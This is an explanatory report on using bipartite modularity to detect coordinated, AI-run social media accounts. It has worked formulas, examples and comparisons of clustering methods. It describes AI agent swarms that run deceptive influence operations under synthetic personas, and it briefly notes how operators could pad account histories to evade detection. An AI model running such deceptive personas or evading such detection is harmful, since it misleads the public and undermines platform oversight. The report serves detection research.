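# Bipartite modularity and the detection of coordinated AI-run accounts

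## What is being detected, and what does an account-content network record?

Bipartite modularity measures how far a network with two kinds of node divides into clusters that are denser than chance would produce. Barber (2007) devised it in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* for data such as people and the events they attend, or legislators and the committees they serve on. Social media accounts and the things they share form the same kind of network, so an investigator can use the measure to look for groups of accounts that push the same material. Some of those groups may consist of AI-run accounts, meaning accounts whose profile, posts or actions come largely from generative AI, whether or not a human operator chooses the message.

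An operator might give fifty AI-run accounts each a name, a face and a temperament, then have them all post links to the same ten articles attacking a proposed tax over a week. Fifty supporters of a football club might also all post links to the same ten articles about the club's new striker in a week, without anyone asking them to, because they read the same sites and care about the same team. In both cases, a chart of who shared what would show fifty accounts connected to ten articles.

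### Automated, AI-generated, coordinated, deceptive

The word "bot" tends to combine four claims, any of which can be true without the others. An account is automated when software triggers its posts. Its content is AI-generated when a model produces the text or pictures. Accounts are coordinated when they act under a common plan, and deceptive when the people behind them mislead others about who they are.

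Automation, AI-generated content, coordination and deception can each occur without the others. An earthquake-alert account that fills in a template from a sensor feed and is labelled as a bot is only automated. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, counts news bots and emergency bots among the benign bots, which are easy to spot because they aren't built to pass for people. A pensioner who has a language model draft her posts, then publishes them by hand under her own name, is only sharing AI-generated content. Activists who agree on a hashtag and an hour, then write their own posts as themselves, are only coordinating. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) and *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) both give one ill-intentioned person with a single fake account as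 an example of deception alone.

Lawmakers have had trouble separating what writes a post from what publishes it. The National Law Review reports that California's bot statute covers automated accounts whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person". An amended bill from the 2025–2026 session, the California Legislature's *CA AB410*, adds the outputs of generative AI to the definition. That makes sense for a disclosure rule, but it applies the word "bot" to both AI-generated content and automated accounts.

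Mixed cases are common, and some are hard to classify. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, then stayed away. They had certainly coordinated, but Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, recount that Facebook's head of security would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, think that social bots amplifying sound public health information are unlikely to amount to strategic misrepresentation. Mannocci and colleagues class Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities as inauthentic but harmless, whereas Malkamäki and colleagues hold that the owner of an anonymous account misrepresents nothing until they pretend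 to be somebody else.

Meta enforces its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy against deception through false identities and applies it "agnostic of content or ideology". The fifty tax accounts would therefore violate the policy even if every article they posted were accurate.

Generative AI makes it necessary to distinguish coordination from autonomy. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of AI use. At the first, people use models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people still largely direct sets of synthetic personas, such as the fifty tax accounts. At the third, groups of AI agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement. At the fourth, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms running influence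 operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, including some in which real people select and repost material drafted by a central AI system. Such a campaign is coordinated and its content is AI-generated, but every account may belong to the person named on it.

### From posts to a table of zeros and ones

To build an account-content network, an investigator first decides what counts as the same content item. Reposts of the same message are the most common choice in the studies that Mannocci and colleagues survey, and others use links, hashtags, mentions, images or near-identical texts. The choice affects which accounts appear to share content. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, wanted to match images from the Hong Kong protests, but could not match them by address because Twitter gives every upload a new one. They reduced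 each image to a histogram of its colours, so that a slightly cropped or brightened copy still counted as the same item. In another case, they expected operators to paraphrase their messages with a language model but keep the hashtags, so they used an account's ordered sequence of at least five hashtags in a day as the item.

The investigator then draws an edge between each account and every item it shared. The result is a bipartite network, which has two kinds of nodes and edges only between nodes of different kinds. A small network can be shown in a table, where 1 marks an edge and 0 marks no edge.

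| | Tax article 1 | Tax article 2 | Club article 1 | Club article 2 | Storm report | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Account C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Account D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Account E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Account F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Degree | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

The degree of a node is its number of edges. An account's degree, counted along its row, measures how active the account is, and an item's degree, counted down its column, measures how popular the item is. Barber writes *k*ᵢ for the degree of account *i* and *d*ⱼ for the degree of item *j*. Each set of degrees adds up to *m*, the total number of edges, which is 14 here.

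A cluster is a set of nodes more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network, and in a bipartite network it can include both accounts and items. Accounts A, B and C belong with the tax articles, and D, E and F with the club articles. The storm report has one edge to each cluster and could go with either. Either way, 13 of the 14 edges lie inside a cluster. Bipartite modularity, written *Q*, is the share of edges inside clusters minus the share expected by chance given every node's degree.

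Suppose that A, B and C are AI-run and that D, E and F are football supporters. Swapping the two groups, along with their articles, leaves the pattern of ones and zeros unchanged, so no calculation that uses only this table can identify which group had an operator.

An investigator may replace each 1 with a count of how often the account shared the item, or with a weight that shrinks as the item becomes more popular, because two accounts that repost the same obscure message have more in common than two that repost the same celebrity. Investigators also usually remove accounts with little activity. Pacheco and colleagues excluded accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images in the Hong Kong data, and accounts with fewer than ten retweets in a study of messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria.

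Many studies then project the network onto accounts, discarding the items and linking any two accounts that share one. In the table, A, B and C become a triangle, D, E and F become another, and the storm report adds a link between B and E. In a plain projection, that accidental link looks the same as the one between A and B, who share two articles. Weighting links by the number of shared items only partly fixes this. Three accounts that all share one article produce the same projection as three accounts where each pair shares a separate article that the third did not share, because each pair has one item in common in both cases. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) makes the general point that a projection keeps only the number of neighbours each pair of nodes shares.

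Projection also makes the network much larger. Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio point out in *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs* that an item of degree *d* produces *d*(*d* − 1)/2 links in the projection, so one article with fifty sharers produces 1,225 links. In a file-sharing network they examined, about 56 million bipartite links became more than 10 billion. A more serious problem for detecting coordination is that the projection of a purely random bipartite network also shows tightly knit neighbourhoods, because everyone who touched the same item is connected to everyone else who did. Latapy and colleagues still regard weighted projections as useful alongside the original network. Barber's score avoids the problem by working on the table directly.

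After projecting, researchers commonly keep only the strongest links. In their study of the 2019 UK general election, Cinelli and colleagues kept the most similar 1% of account pairs and treated every account in those pairs as coordinated. This is a workable way to rank accounts for inspection, but it is a weak test for coordination because every dataset has a top 1%, even if no accounts in it were coordinated.

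### What the table leaves out

Mannocci and colleagues describe an action on a platform by its type, target, content and timestamp. A table of zeros and ones records only which account shared which content item. It omits timing, so fifty accounts that post a link within the same minute produce the same column of ones as fifty that share it over a month. It also omits wording, unless the text is itself the content item, so an account that shares an article to praise it and one that shares it to mock it each get a 1. Wording can mislead even when it is recorded. Pacheco and colleagues warn that the share buttons on news websites generate identical messages from unrelated people.

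An investigator can recover some of this by changing the columns. To look for cryptocurrency price manipulation, Pacheco and colleagues made each column a half-hour window, so accounts counted as similar if they posted at the same times. That table recorded timing but not content. In another table, they used account handles as columns and found groups of accounts that passed the same handles among themselves. But each row is still only a label for an account, and it doesn't identify who registered the account, what software runs it or which model writes for it.

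Intent is the hardest thing to infer. Malkamäki and colleagues argue that it usually cannot be verified directly, because campaigners use the same posts and reposts as everybody else, so they recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Among accounts posting images about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found three suspicious clusters totalling 315 accounts, one posting images in favour of the protests and two posting images against them. They could show that these accounts circulated the same pictures far more than others did, but could not tell from the sharing alone whether the accounts were malicious or run by software.

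### Why investigators turned from accounts to groups

Detection starts from shared content, despite all that is missing from the table, because judging accounts one at a time stopped working. Cresci dates the first study of automated-account detection on social networks to January 2010. Early researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples and applied it to each account separately, assuming that every bot had some feature that distinguished it from a real account. Bot makers responded with fuller profiles, stolen photographs, real followers and long stretches of harmless posting. In one experiment that Cresci reports, hundreds of technically skilled users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones only 24%. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. These results predate today's language models, so there is little reason to expect people to do better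 now.

An operator can make each account convincing but still needs many accounts to reach an audience, which leaves traces across the group. In an example from Pacheco and colleagues, one account changing its handle is unremarkable, but a set of accounts rotating the same handles is unlikely to be a coincidence. Group detection methods began to appear in 2012 and 2013. Among the 236 detectors that Cresci classified, new group detectors first outnumbered new single-account detectors in 2018. Group methods also catch campaigns that a search for automation would miss. When Pacheco and colleagues ran bot-scoring software on the suspicious accounts from three of their cases, most of the accounts in two of the cases scored as human.

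The gain came with a new kind of error. Cresci notes that a small, loosely coordinated set of bots may leave too little evidence to find, and that a group of highly coordinated humans may look automated. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* reports that there was no known successful attempt to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination automatically. A later survey by Mannocci and colleagues says that the field still lacks well-defined null models, which are random networks or processes that keep chosen features of the data and provide a baseline without coordination.

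Whether a cluster of similar accounts counts as coordinated depends partly on the definition. Cinelli and colleagues define coordination as an unexpected, suspicious or exceptional similarity between users. By that definition, fifty supporters who share the same ten articles may well be coordinated, and a tight cluster is close to proof of coordination. This report defines coordination as acting under a common plan, so similarity is only evidence, and an analyst still has to show that the evidence favours a plan over shared enthusiasm.

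A cluster can score highly because its members share the same content, whether or not they coordinated. If the tax accounts and the football supporters fill in identical blocks of ones, they contribute the same amount to *Q*. How often this happens is an empirical question. Real supporters may skip half the articles and share content on other subjects, while an operator's accounts may share every article on the list. An operator who knows about this difference can instruct the accounts to share content on other subjects too.

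## How does Barber's bipartite modularity score a cluster?

Barber's score counts the edges inside a cluster and subtracts the number expected by chance. The raw count is weak evidence of coordination, because any fifty busy accounts will have some articles in common, especially if the articles are popular.

### The formula

An investigator first assigns every account and every item to exactly one cluster. The score of that assignment is

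*Q* = (1/*m*) × Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m*)

The sum covers every pair of an account *i* and an item *j* in the same cluster. *A*ᵢⱼ is the pair's entry in the table of zeros and ones, *k*ᵢ is the account's degree, *d*ⱼ is the item's degree, and *m* is the total number of edges. *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m* is the number of edges expected between them by chance. Dividing the sum by *m* converts it from a number of edges to a share of all edges.

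The expected number comes from a null model that keeps each account as active and each item as popular as in the real data, but randomises who shared what. This is like cutting all *m* edges in half, which leaves account *i* with *k*ᵢ loose ends and item *j* with *d*ⱼ, then joining account ends to item ends at random. Item *j* has *d*ⱼ of the *m* item ends, so each of account *i*'s ends has a *d*ⱼ/*m* chance of being joined to item *j*. Across the account's *k*ᵢ ends, the expected number of edges between the two is *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m*.

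Barber reaches the same result with algebra. He assumes, as in ordinary modularity, that the expected number of edges between an account and an item is proportional to the product of their degrees, or *Ck*ᵢ*d*ⱼ for some constant *C*. Summed over all accounts, this must equal the item's actual degree, *d*ⱼ. The accounts' degrees add up to *m*, so the sum is *Cmd*ⱼ, and *C* must be 1/*m*.

It is usually easier to calculate the score one cluster at a time. Miyauchi and Sukegawa (2013), in *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard*, write the contribution of a cluster *c* in a form equivalent to

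*e_c*/*m* − *K_c D_c*/*m*²

Here *e_c* is the number of edges inside the cluster, *K_c* is the total degree of its accounts and *D_c* is the total degree of its items. Both totals include edges that leave the cluster. The two formulas agree because adding up *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ over every account-item pair in the cluster gives *K_c* times *D_c*. *Q* is the sum of all the clusters' contributions.

The formula also works when edges have weights. *Improved community detection in weighted bipartite networks* (Beckett, 2016) replaces each 1 in the table with the edge's weight, each degree with the sum of the node's edge weights, and *m* with the total weight.

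### Six accounts and six articles

Suppose accounts a1, a2 and a3 each share articles x1, x2 and x3, while accounts b1, b2 and b3 each share articles y1, y2 and y3. That makes 18 edges. Account a1 also shares y1, and b1 also shares x1, which adds two edges between the groups and brings *m* to 20. Accounts a1 and b1 and articles x1 and y1 have degree 4, and every other account and article has degree 3.

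One partition groups the a accounts with the x articles and the b accounts with the y articles. The first cluster contains 9 edges. Its accounts have a total degree of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, and so do its articles. It contributes 9/20 − (10 × 10)/400 = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The other cluster has the same counts and also contributes 0.20, so *Q* is 0.40.

The table below shows the same calculation pair by pair. Each entry is *A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m*, the actual number of edges minus the expected number.

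| | x1 | x2 | x3 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| a2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| a3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| b1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b2 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| b3 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The nine entries in the top left add up to 4, so the first cluster contributes 4/20, or 0.20. Every row and column adds up to zero because the null model gives each node its real degree. Putting everything in one cluster therefore gives a score of exactly 0, because the cluster contains all 20 edges and the null model predicts 20.

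Other assignments score below 0.40. Moving article y1 into the first cluster adds the edge from a1 but loses the edges from b1, b2 and b3, so *Q* falls to 0.30. Grouping the a accounts with the y articles and the b accounts with the x articles gives −0.40, because each cluster then has one edge, compared with the five expected by chance.

The score of 0.40 is out of a maximum of 0.50, the most that two clusters can reach. This network would score 0.50 if the two crossing edges were removed. Ten equal clusters with no edges between them would score 0.90. Beckett points out that a network's size and number of links affect the scores it can reach, so he divides *Q* by the score the same clusters would have if every edge fell inside a cluster. In this example that gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. An investigator therefore can't pick a fixed value of *Q* and treat every network above it as suspicious.

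The storm report from the earlier table of tax and club articles shows how an article shared by both groups affects the score. One tax account and one club account shared it, and each group has half of the network's edges. We would therefore expect one edge from each group to the report by chance. This matches the actual number, so the report adds nothing to *Q* in either cluster.

### Edges between quiet accounts and obscure items

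In the six-account example, the edge between a2 and x2, which both have degree 3, adds 0.55/20 to the score. The edge between a1 and x1, which both have degree 4, adds 0.20/20. It adds less because an edge between nodes with higher degrees is more likely to occur by chance.

The gap can be much larger in real data. In a network with 10,000 edges, the expected number of edges between an account that shared four items and an item shared by five accounts is 4 × 5/10,000 = 0.002, so an edge between them adds almost its full value. For an account that shared 200 items and an item shared by 40 accounts, the expected number is 0.8, so an edge adds about a fifth as much. Most pairs in a large network are like the first, so the deduction mainly affects very active accounts and very popular items.

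This discount is sensible up to a point. If 100 accounts had shared the popular item, the expected number of edges would be 2, even though a table of zeros and ones allows at most one edge between an account and an item. The pair would then lower *Q* by 1/10,000 although the account did share the item. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Module identification in bipartite and directed networks*, note the same weakness in a related measure, whose null model also allows repeated edges between the same pair. They consider it appropriate only when every degree is much smaller than the total number of edges. For Barber's score, the expected number exceeds 1 whenever the product of the two degrees exceeds *m*. Software that posts hundreds of links a day can easily push an account into this range. Other null models correct the expected value for such accounts.

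### Other ways to score the same network

Barber adapted his score from ordinary modularity, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004 for networks with one kind of node. An investigator can apply ordinary modularity to an account-content network by ignoring the difference between accounts and items. The contribution of a cluster is then

*e_c*/*m* − ((*K_c* + *D_c*)/2*m*)²

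The null model behind this formula lets any two nodes connect, so half of the edges it predicts join two accounts or two items, which can't happen in the real network. Barber observes that every pair of accounts or pair of items in the same cluster therefore lowers the score. His version counts those pairs as zero.

In practice, ordinary modularity and Barber's version often give similar scores. Ordinary modularity deducts too much for same-side pairs, but it also predicts only half as many edges between accounts and items as Barber's null model does. These two errors cancel when a cluster's accounts and items have the same total degree, as in the six-account example, where both scores are 0.40. Otherwise ordinary modularity is lower than Barber's by ((*K_c* − *D_c*)/2*m*)² for each cluster. This would affect a campaign whose accounts pad their histories with unrelated links, since their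 total degree would be much higher than that of the articles they were promoting.

Guimerà and colleagues instead score groups of accounts only. They count the items each pair of accounts has in common and add up the counts for pairs in the same cluster. They then divide by the total for all pairs and subtract the share expected from the accounts' degrees. In the six-account example, the total for all pairs is 24, of which 18 comes from pairs in the same group. The share is 0.75 and the expected share is 0.33, so the score is 0.42.

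Guimerà and colleagues argue that two people who often work on the same teams usually belong in the same cluster, whether or not those teams form a cluster of their own. Their measure would suit an investigator who only wants a list of accounts. The investigator can also run it on the items, but the resulting clusters may not match the clusters of accounts.

Many researchers instead project the network onto accounts and apply ordinary modularity to the result. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), for example, built separate account-content networks for hashtags, links and other kinds of content, then projected each onto accounts.

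The six-account example shows how projection can obscure a clear pattern. Projection links every pair of accounts that shared an item. Because a1 shared y1, it gains links to b1, b2 and b3, and b1 similarly gains links to all the a accounts. The original network had 18 edges within the groups and two between them. A plain projection, which ignores how many items a pair has in common, has six links within the groups and five between them.

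| Method | Groups | Score with two clusters | Score with one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber's score | Accounts and items | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ordinary modularity, no projection | Accounts and items | 0.40 | 0 |
| One-sided measure | Accounts | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary modularity, weighted projection | Accounts | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ordinary modularity, plain projection | Accounts | 0.05 | 0 |

The scores come from different null models, so it is better to compare each one with the single-cluster score for the same measure than with the scores in other rows. The one-sided measure's single-cluster score is not zero because the measure leaves out the pairing of each account with itself. In the plain projection, the correct split scores only slightly higher than a single cluster of all six accounts. Weighting each link by the number of shared items restores most of the contrast, because a1 and a2 share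 three articles while a1 and b2 share one.

Guimerà and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. They built networks of 128 people in four equal groups and 128 teams of 14, and varied the probability that each place on a team was reserved for a member of one particular group. Plain projection recovered the groups less accurately than the other methods at every setting. Adding teams helped the other methods but eventually ruined plain projection, because almost every pair of people had shared a team.

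Weighted projection and the one-sided measure performed equally well, and both recovered the groups almost perfectly once half of the places were reserved. Guimerà and colleagues also proved that the two are equivalent when all teams are the same size. When team sizes differed, each did slightly better in some cases. The equivalence would not hold for most social media data, because the number of people who share a given link or hashtag varies enormously.

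### Eighteen women and fourteen events

Barber tested his score on a dataset that sociologists have long used to compare clustering methods. In the 1930s, ethnographers recorded which of 14 social events each of 18 women attended in and around Natchez, Mississippi. The women correspond to accounts and the events to items.

Barber ran his search 500,000 times from random starting points, and the best assignment he found had four clusters and a *Q* of 0.34554. For comparison, he split an unweighted projection of the women in two with a standard method, then assigned each event to whichever group gave the highest score. This grouping had a *Q* of only 0.21866. On the projection, Barber's four clusters had negative ordinary modularity, so an analyst working from it would have preferred to put all 18 women in one group.

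The gap between 0.346 and 0.219 makes projection in general look worse than it is. Barber scored both groupings with his own measure, which only his method maximises. He also used an unweighted projection, which works especially badly on this data because most of the women attended a few central events. When Guimerà and colleagues analysed the same data, their weighted projection and their one-sided measure produced identical groups. Those groups matched the ethnographers' division of the women, with one exception.

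The ethnographers, who knew the town, had described two groups with one woman belonging to both. Their division scores 0.318 or 0.311 on Barber's measure, depending on which group she is assigned to. The highest-scoring assignment has twice as many clusters as they described. The extra clusters may be real subdivisions, but the score alone can't show whether they are.

Other versions of modularity produce different numbers of clusters. *A Unified Community Detection, Visualization and Analysis method* (Crampes and Plantié, 2013) applied ordinary modularity to the two-sided network and found three clusters. *Hierarchical Community Detection in Bipartite Networks* (Ghosh and Bassler, 2026) multiplied each cluster's contribution by a power of its density, which is the share of possible edges that exist. Varying the power produced two, three, four, five or six clusters. The two-cluster version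 was close to the ethnographers' division, the third cluster consisted of women who attended few events, and the four-cluster version matched Barber's exactly. So an investigator who finds four clusters of accounts should not conclude that there were four operators.

### Arthur's comparison of five algorithms

Eighteen women are too few to show which method works best in general. *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks* (Arthur, 2019) compared five algorithms on simulated networks with known communities and on four real networks. Two algorithms clustered the two-sided network directly, one by maximising ordinary modularity and the other by maximising Barber's score. Two others clustered a weighted projection, one using ordinary modularity and the other using a new version whose null model randomises the original network before projecting it. The fifth, dual projection, clustered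 each side separately in its own projection, then joined clusters from the two sides to maximise Barber's score.

Each simulated network had four communities with about 250 nodes of each kind. Arthur cut a fraction of the edges and reconnected them at random, then used two measures of how well each algorithm recovered the original communities. Homogeneity is highest when no cluster mixes nodes from different communities, and completeness is highest when no community is split between clusters. For someone investigating accounts, low homogeneity means innocent people are grouped with an operation, and low completeness means one operation looks like several.

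When degrees varied only moderately around an average, the algorithms that used projection recovered the communities about as well as those that worked on the two-sided network. Maximising ordinary modularity on the two-sided network also produced almost the same Barber score as maximising Barber's score directly.

The methods' results diverged when Arthur used power-law degrees, in which most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. This is the more realistic case for social media. Clustering the two-sided network directly gave the most homogeneous clusters when very high degrees were rarer among the nodes that projection would remove than among those it would keep. In the opposite case, projection gave more homogeneous clusters. An investigator grouping accounts would therefore compare the distributions of item popularity and account activity before choosing a method. Dual projection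 gave the best balance of homogeneity and completeness across the range Arthur tested, and he recommends it where computing time allows.

These results weaken the claim that Barber's score is simply better than projection. They also show that maximising modularity tends to split communities. In most of Arthur's tests, the clusters were more homogeneous than complete, so two accounts in the same cluster probably belonged together, but two in different clusters might have as well.

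Arthur also found that a high score can be misleading. As he randomised more edges, the score of the true communities fell steadily, but the algorithms kept finding other clusters that scored higher. On the three larger real networks, which linked writers to their works, scientists to their papers and people to crimes, all five algorithms found clusters with a modularity above 0.8 by his projected measure, but they did not find the same clusters. On the network of scientists, the clusters found by dual projection and those found by the algorithms that worked on the two-sided network had a similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical.

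Ecologists, who use modularity to group species with the places or species they interact with, have found similar disagreements. Thébault (2013), in *Identifying compartments in presence–absence matrices and bipartite networks*, compared three versions of modularity on test tables and 279 real datasets. The versions disagreed more about what belonged in the clusters than about whether a table contained significant clusters. Disagreement about membership is more serious for an investigator who intends to name accounts. *Clustering methods differ in their ability to detect patterns in ecological networks* compared seven clustering methods on several thousand simulated networks and put modularity maximisation among the best three, but not first. For tables of zeros and ones, the best method found clusters by looking for the edges that act as bridges between them.

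Falconi, Cimini and Villegas (2026) give a reason to be careful with projection on large networks. In *Two-mode geometry controls multiscale organization in bipartite systems*, they merged similar nodes step by step to build a tree of nested clusters, once from the two-sided network and once from its projection. The two trees agreed for the Natchez women but only partly for larger networks, such as viruses and their hosts or countries and their exports. Projection records direct overlap between two nodes but distorts longer chains, in which two accounts share no items but both overlap with a third. The result supports keeping the items in the analysis, but it isn't evidence for Barber's formula in particular, which the study did not use.

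### Reading a cluster through its items

Clustering with Barber's score groups items along with accounts, so an analyst can see from the items what a group is pushing. This is useful even if another method groups the accounts more accurately. In the six-account example, the cluster containing a1, a2 and a3 also contains x1, x2 and x3, the items they have in common.

Barber, Faria and colleagues (2008), in *Searching for Communities in Bipartite Networks*, did this with research projects funded by the European Union and the organisations taking part. In one funding programme they found 14 clusters with a *Q* of 0.602, using only the record of which organisations joined which projects. They then counted the official subject labels on the projects in each cluster. In one cluster the most common labels were agriculture, food and fisheries, so they named it "Food". To measure how distinctive it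 was, they summed the absolute differences between each label's share in the cluster and its share in the whole network. The result was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. An analyst could do the same with the topics of articles or the websites that published them.

*Variation across Scales* (2020) sorted Twitter users and hashtags into six clusters and interpreted them in a similar way, labelling each one from its five most common hashtags. The topics included politics, live streaming and Korean pop music. Repeating the analysis on an incomplete sample, with about 54% of the tweets that contained hashtags, changed the clusters. Investigators who depend on a platform's partial data feed may therefore find different groups from those in the full data.

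Assigning each account to a single cluster can also mislead. Crampes and Plantié used ordinary modularity to cluster 274 people and 644 photographs from one woman's Facebook account. This grouped her with people she had met only a few times. More than 200 photographs showed her alone, and these had formed a cluster around her, even though she also appeared in photographs from most of the other clusters. Crampes and Plantié suggest calculating what share of a node's edges goes to each cluster. By that measure, a1 belongs three-quarters to its own group and one-quarter to the other. An AI-run account that spends half its time posting about football would also be split between clusters.

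### What earns a high score

The only properties of a cluster that affect its contribution are the number of edges inside it, the total degree of its accounts and the total degree of its items. The arrangement of the edges inside it therefore makes no difference. A cluster scores well when it contains many edges and its members have few edges elsewhere.

Barber's modularity can give a suspicious cluster and an innocent one the same score. Suppose we replace a1, a2 and a3 with nine accounts that all share one popular article. One of the nine also shares y1, and b1 also shares the popular article. The new cluster has nine edges inside it, its accounts' degrees sum to 10, and its single article has degree 10. It contributes 0.20, the same as the three accounts that shared the same three articles, even though only that earlier cluster is at least mildly suspicious. Ghosh and Bassler's density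 adjustment would not separate the two clusters, because each contains every possible edge. Removing accounts with few items would separate them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* dropped any account with fewer than five distinct items of the kind under study.

The score also can't reflect timing, wording or ownership, because the table omits them. Even a perfect measure of density wouldn't solve this problem. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports that, for nearly every kind of activity examined, one can always extract a group of accounts that act together unusually often, and that the group's density doesn't indicate how well it matches a real information operation.

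## How is the highest-scoring partition found, and how far can it be trusted?

To find clusters with Barber's formula, an investigator has to search for the partition, or assignment of nodes to clusters, with the highest score. Scoring every partition is impossible except in tiny networks. Even the six accounts and six articles in the earlier example allow more than four million partitions.

### Barber's alternating search

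Barber designed a search method called BRIM, short for "bipartite, recursively induced modules". It works because *Q* only counts pairs made up of one account and one item. Once every item has a cluster, the best cluster for an account depends on the items alone, not on where the other accounts go. BRIM therefore alternates between the two sides:

1. Assign every item to a cluster, for example at random.
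2. For each account, count its edges to the items in each cluster and subtract the number expected by chance. Move the account to the cluster with the highest result.
3. Keep the accounts where they are and move each item in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *Q* stops rising.

In the six-account example, suppose the x articles are in the first cluster and the y articles are in the second. Account a1 has degree 4, and the articles in each cluster have a total degree of 10, so the expected number of edges from a1 to each cluster is 4 × 10/20 = 2. The account shared three articles in the first cluster, for a score of 3 − 2 = 1, and one in the second, for a score of 1 − 2 = −1, so BRIM puts it in the first cluster.

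The search can also recover from a poor start. Suppose x3 and y1 begin in each other's clusters. Account a1 scores 0.8 in the first cluster and −0.8 in the second, so it joins the first. The other accounts also join their own groups, although b1 does so narrowly, with 0.2 against −0.2. At this point *Q* is 0.15. BRIM then reassigns the articles, which moves x3 and y1 back to their own groups and raises *Q* to 0.40.

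*Q* can't fall during the search, because every node can stay where it is. But the search can stop at a local maximum, a partition that no further step improves even though a better one exists. Suppose the two most popular articles, x1 and y1, start in one cluster and the other four in another. Accounts a1 and b1 each score 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 with the popular articles, and the other four accounts each score 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 with the rest. Moving an article then wouldn't raise *Q*, so BRIM stops with a *Q* of 0.08. The resulting partition separates the busy accounts from the quiet ones and misses both groups.

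BRIM also needs a maximum number of clusters, though some may end up empty. Barber's adaptive version searches for this number, starting with one cluster, where *Q* is 0. It then doubles the number allowed, moves half of the nodes at random into the new clusters and runs BRIM again. It keeps doubling while *Q* rises. Once *Q* drops, it tries numbers in between, halving the interval until it finds one that gives a higher *Q* than the numbers on either side.

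Barber tested both versions on company boards in Scotland in 1904–5, using a connected network of 131 directors and 86 firms. Starting with each director in a separate cluster gave a *Q* of 0.566, and starting with all of them in one cluster gave 0.399. Random starts did better than either. Up to 86 clusters were possible, but the best results came from searches limited to fewer than thirty, and the network seemed to have about twenty groups. Two of the three adaptive runs Barber shows beat all of the fixed-limit runs, which were far more numerous.

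BRIM's starting point affected the result even for the 18 Natchez women. One simple start reached the best known score of 0.346, while another stopped at two clusters with a score of 0.321. An investigator who runs BRIM once could therefore report half as many clusters as one who runs it many times.

### Why there is no fast exact method

Miyauchi and Sukegawa proved that maximising Barber's score is NP-hard, so no algorithm can find the best partition of every network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

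The proof shows that anyone who could maximise *Q* quickly could also quickly solve 3-PARTITION, a number puzzle known to be hard. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into sets of three that all have the same total. The list 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 can be, because it splits into two sets of 2, 2 and 3, each totalling 7. For long lists, the puzzle can be extremely difficult.

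Miyauchi and Sukegawa turn the list into a network. For each set to be filled, they build a block in which every account shares every item. For each number on the list, they add one account and one item, and connect them to every block with that number of edges. They also attach star-shaped groups to these extra nodes to control how these nodes behave. They then show that the best partition never splits or merges blocks and places each extra node with one of the blocks, so the only remaining choice is which block each number joins.

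Each number adds the same count of edges to whichever block it joins, so the choice of block mainly affects the deduction for chance. That deduction is smallest when the blocks have equal totals, for the same reason that 7² + 7² is less than 6² + 8². The network therefore reaches a certain target score only if the list can be divided into blocks with equal totals.

The proof concerns the worst case, and real data may be much easier than a network built to encode a puzzle. Because of the proof, investigators with large datasets use heuristics, fast methods that look for a good partition without guaranteeing the best one.

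### Faster searches

Label propagation starts by giving each node its own label. Nodes then repeatedly adopt labels from their neighbours, and those that end up with the same label form a cluster. *Quantitative Function and Algorithm for Community Detection in Bipartite Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes how Barber and Clark adapted this method to maximise bipartite modularity, and how Liu and Murata then improved it.

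The Louvain method is the standard choice for large networks. As *Generalized L-Modularity for Community Detection Beyond Simple Temporal Networks* (2026) describes it, each node first joins whichever neighbouring cluster raises the score most. The method then shrinks each cluster to a single node and repeats the process, so whole clusters can move together. A later version, Leiden, adds a step that guarantees well-connected clusters. Another version, bi-Louvain, keeps the two kinds of node apart when it shrinks the clusters.

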